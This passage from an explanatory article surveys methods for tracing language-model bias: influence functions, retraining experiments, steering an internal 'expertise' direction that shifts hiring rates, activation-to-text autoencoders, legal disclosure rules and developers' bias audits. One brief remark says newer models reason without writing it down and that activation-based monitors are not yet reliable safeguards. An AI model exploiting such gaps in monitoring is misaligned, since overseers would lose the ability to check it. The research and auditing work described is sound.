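In a made-up model with two parameters, an answer has the gradient (1, 2), document A has (3, 1) and document B has (1, 2). Without the correction, A scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and B scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. With the correction, if the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, A scores 3 + 2/4 = 3.5 and B scores 1 + 4/4 = 2. The correction therefore determines which document looks more influential, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, because with 8 billion parameters H would have 64 billion billion entries.

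Practical methods therefore approximate H and compress the gradients. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. They shrank each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which still left about 24 trillion numbers in total. To check the results, they trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

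Their method was the best at finding passages that influenced the model, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact in question. Many of the influential passages never stated the fact and only reinforced general expectations, such as which names or countries are common. If preferences work the same way, a model may recommend a city partly because of text that doesn't recommend it.

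Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three influence methods on models for which they knew the right answer. They trained small models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the model trained on the full corpus learned, they checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences highly. Even with the best method, sentences that mention both halves made up at most 35% of the top ten in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. For one grammatical pattern, the methods reached up to 86%.

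Removing the sentences did not remove most of the facts either. By the paper's figures, the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and its counterpart failed on only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can guess a capital from related facts. But a developer who deleted every article praising a city could find that the model still recommends it.

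These models learned from at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the methods may do better on large ones. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages more often stated the fact as models and corpora grew. But the formula estimates the effect of removing a single document, and scale does not fix that limitation. If a million articles led a model to favour a city, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this kind of estimate can miss the effects of whole groups. A better experiment for a bias is to remove or rewrite an entire category of text and retrain a small model. Feng and colleagues did the reverse by adding partisan text.

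### Finding a concept inside a model

Other researchers examine the model itself. As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations, and some concepts correspond to a direction in them. Fuentes and Mueller, whose finding of hidden demographic associations came up earlier, looked for a model's estimate of how competent its user is. They wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which the user sounds like a novice. The direction, e, is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second. A prompt with activation h then gets the expertise score

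(h · e) ÷ |e|

which measures how far the activation lies in that direction. If e were (3, 4), with a length of 5, an activation of (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2 and one of (1, 1) would score 1.4.

A direction found this way might represent something else, such as formal language, so Fuentes and Mueller tested it on three open models. They asked 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations and added a line stating the user's job. Scores were nearly always higher when the job matched the question. They also used steering, which means adding multiples of e to the model's activations while it answers. Steering towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, and steering the other way made them simpler.

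They then changed only the user's demographic details. Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to users who called themselves White or Black than to Hispanic or Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, so the models don't share one familiar stereotype. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly with race or gender. It is unclear how firm the internal differences are. Fuentes and Mueller present them as implicit biases, but write beneath the chart of expertise scores that they saw no significant differences by gender or race.

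In a second test, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job from 111 résumés, with names that signalled race and gender. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Steering, however, changed them a great deal:

| Model | Pushed towards "novice" | No steering | Pushed towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
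| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the demographic differences do, since a deliberate push may be much larger than the shift a name produces. The direction also predicts Llama's ordinary hiring decisions poorly, since the applicants Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller attribute this to the model's reliance on other qualities, such as teamwork.

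### Is an unexpressed association a bias?

Fuentes and Mueller count an association inside a model as a bias even if it never affects the model's answers. They define bias as a mechanism by which irrelevant attributes affect a model's internal reasoning about what a person can do. If bias instead means a systematic departure of the answers from a reference standard, such an association isn't a bias, however large it is.

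There are still practical reasons to worry about such an association. Reading level is a crude measure, and a model could give two users equally complex answers while steering one of them towards less ambitious jobs. Fine-tuning and adversarial prompts can also bring out behaviour that post-training had suppressed, so a developer who adapts a model for career advice might cause an association that seemed harmless in earlier tests to affect that advice.

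On the other hand, a model has to represent a stereotype to recognize one in a novel or a discrimination complaint, and people know stereotypes that they don't act on. Some of the measured differences may also be reasonable inferences. Fuentes and Mueller treat income as irrelevant to competence once a person's profession and education are fixed, but in half of their prompts the user states only a demographic detail. Someone who knows only that a user has a high income might sensibly guess that the user has more professional training. The prompts that also state a profession are a fairer test. In those prompts the gaps usually shrank, although they often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

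The disagreement matters most if the association affects the answer to some realistic request. Researchers can look for such a request by removing the direction from the activations and checking which answers change. The internal score helps them decide where to look. For recommendations, a tester could similarly find a direction for "good place to found a company" and see whether the score changes with the city's name when the listed facts are identical.

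### Translating activations into words

Finding a direction requires someone to think of the concept first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this by training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions mention traits that a model could infer about its user, such as gender or occupation, even though nobody asked about them. For an auditor, an inferred trait is only a candidate for a paired test, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

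Interpretability researchers now give tools like this more attention than complete explanations of how models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand models fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translated activations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

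None of this work has yet produced a general list of a model's biases. Researchers can test a suspected association inside a model, and sometimes find one they did not suspect, but they still need to show that the association changes the model's advice.

### What outsiders can see

All of these methods need access that most outsiders lack. Anyone can study the activations of open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama, but their developers have not released the full training corpora. The OLMo models come with both weights and training corpora. Outsiders usually have neither for the leading commercial models, so they can test the answers but can only guess at the causes by studying Common Crawl and open models.

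The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. Such a summary could reveal a reliance on American news sites, but not how often a city appears in the articles or what they say about it.

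The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to examine their data for possible biases. Most of these rules were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A general chatbot that suggests restaurants or cities would not normally count as high-risk.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent audit within the past year and published results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not disclosure of training data. An audit can satisfy the law without explaining what causes a gap between groups. An executive order of July 2025 directed US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it does not require vendors to disclose their training data. Vendors can support their case with documents such as system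 prompts and evaluations, and agencies are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

### Developers' audits of their own models

Developers can search their own corpora and inspect their own models, so their published audits could in principle answer questions that outsiders can't. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten such audits: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. The audits contained 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

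Shieh and Monroe-White classify 17 of the 23 evaluations as "seeing red" to some degree, meaning that they assume a hostile user, try to provoke a biased answer or start from openly harmful material such as hate speech. One OpenAI example asks for jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, and the model passes if it refuses. But ordinary requests can also produce stereotypes. When researchers asked a model for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, it made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the one who needed help.

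A single story like that proves little, since some struggling students are named Maria. The harm appears when the same roles recur across many stories, so a test that scores one output at a time for toxicity will miss it.

The review's other main criticism is that developers use models to measure the harm. Anthropic's audit used conversations labelled with an OpenAI tool, OpenAI's relied on a Google toxicity scorer, and Meta's used text generated by GPT-3. A bias in any of these tools could affect the audit without being noticed.

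The count of 17 depends on how broadly one applies "to some degree", and some of the remaining evaluations are useful. In one, Anthropic changed the applicant's race in law school admissions and job offer scenarios and compared the resulting decisions, much as outside researchers do. Shieh and Monroe-White object that many of these scenarios were hypothetical and that a model had written the prompts. This limits how far the results apply to real decisions, but the paired comparison is still useful.

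The review covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. The political tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2025 use requests closer to ordinary use, which partly addresses the first complaint. The second complaint still applies to Anthropic's test, which used models as graders. Both tests concern politics, so they don't show whether a model neglects certain industries or towns. A developer could investigate that more thoroughly than any outsider, by listing the towns its model never recommends and searching its training data for them.
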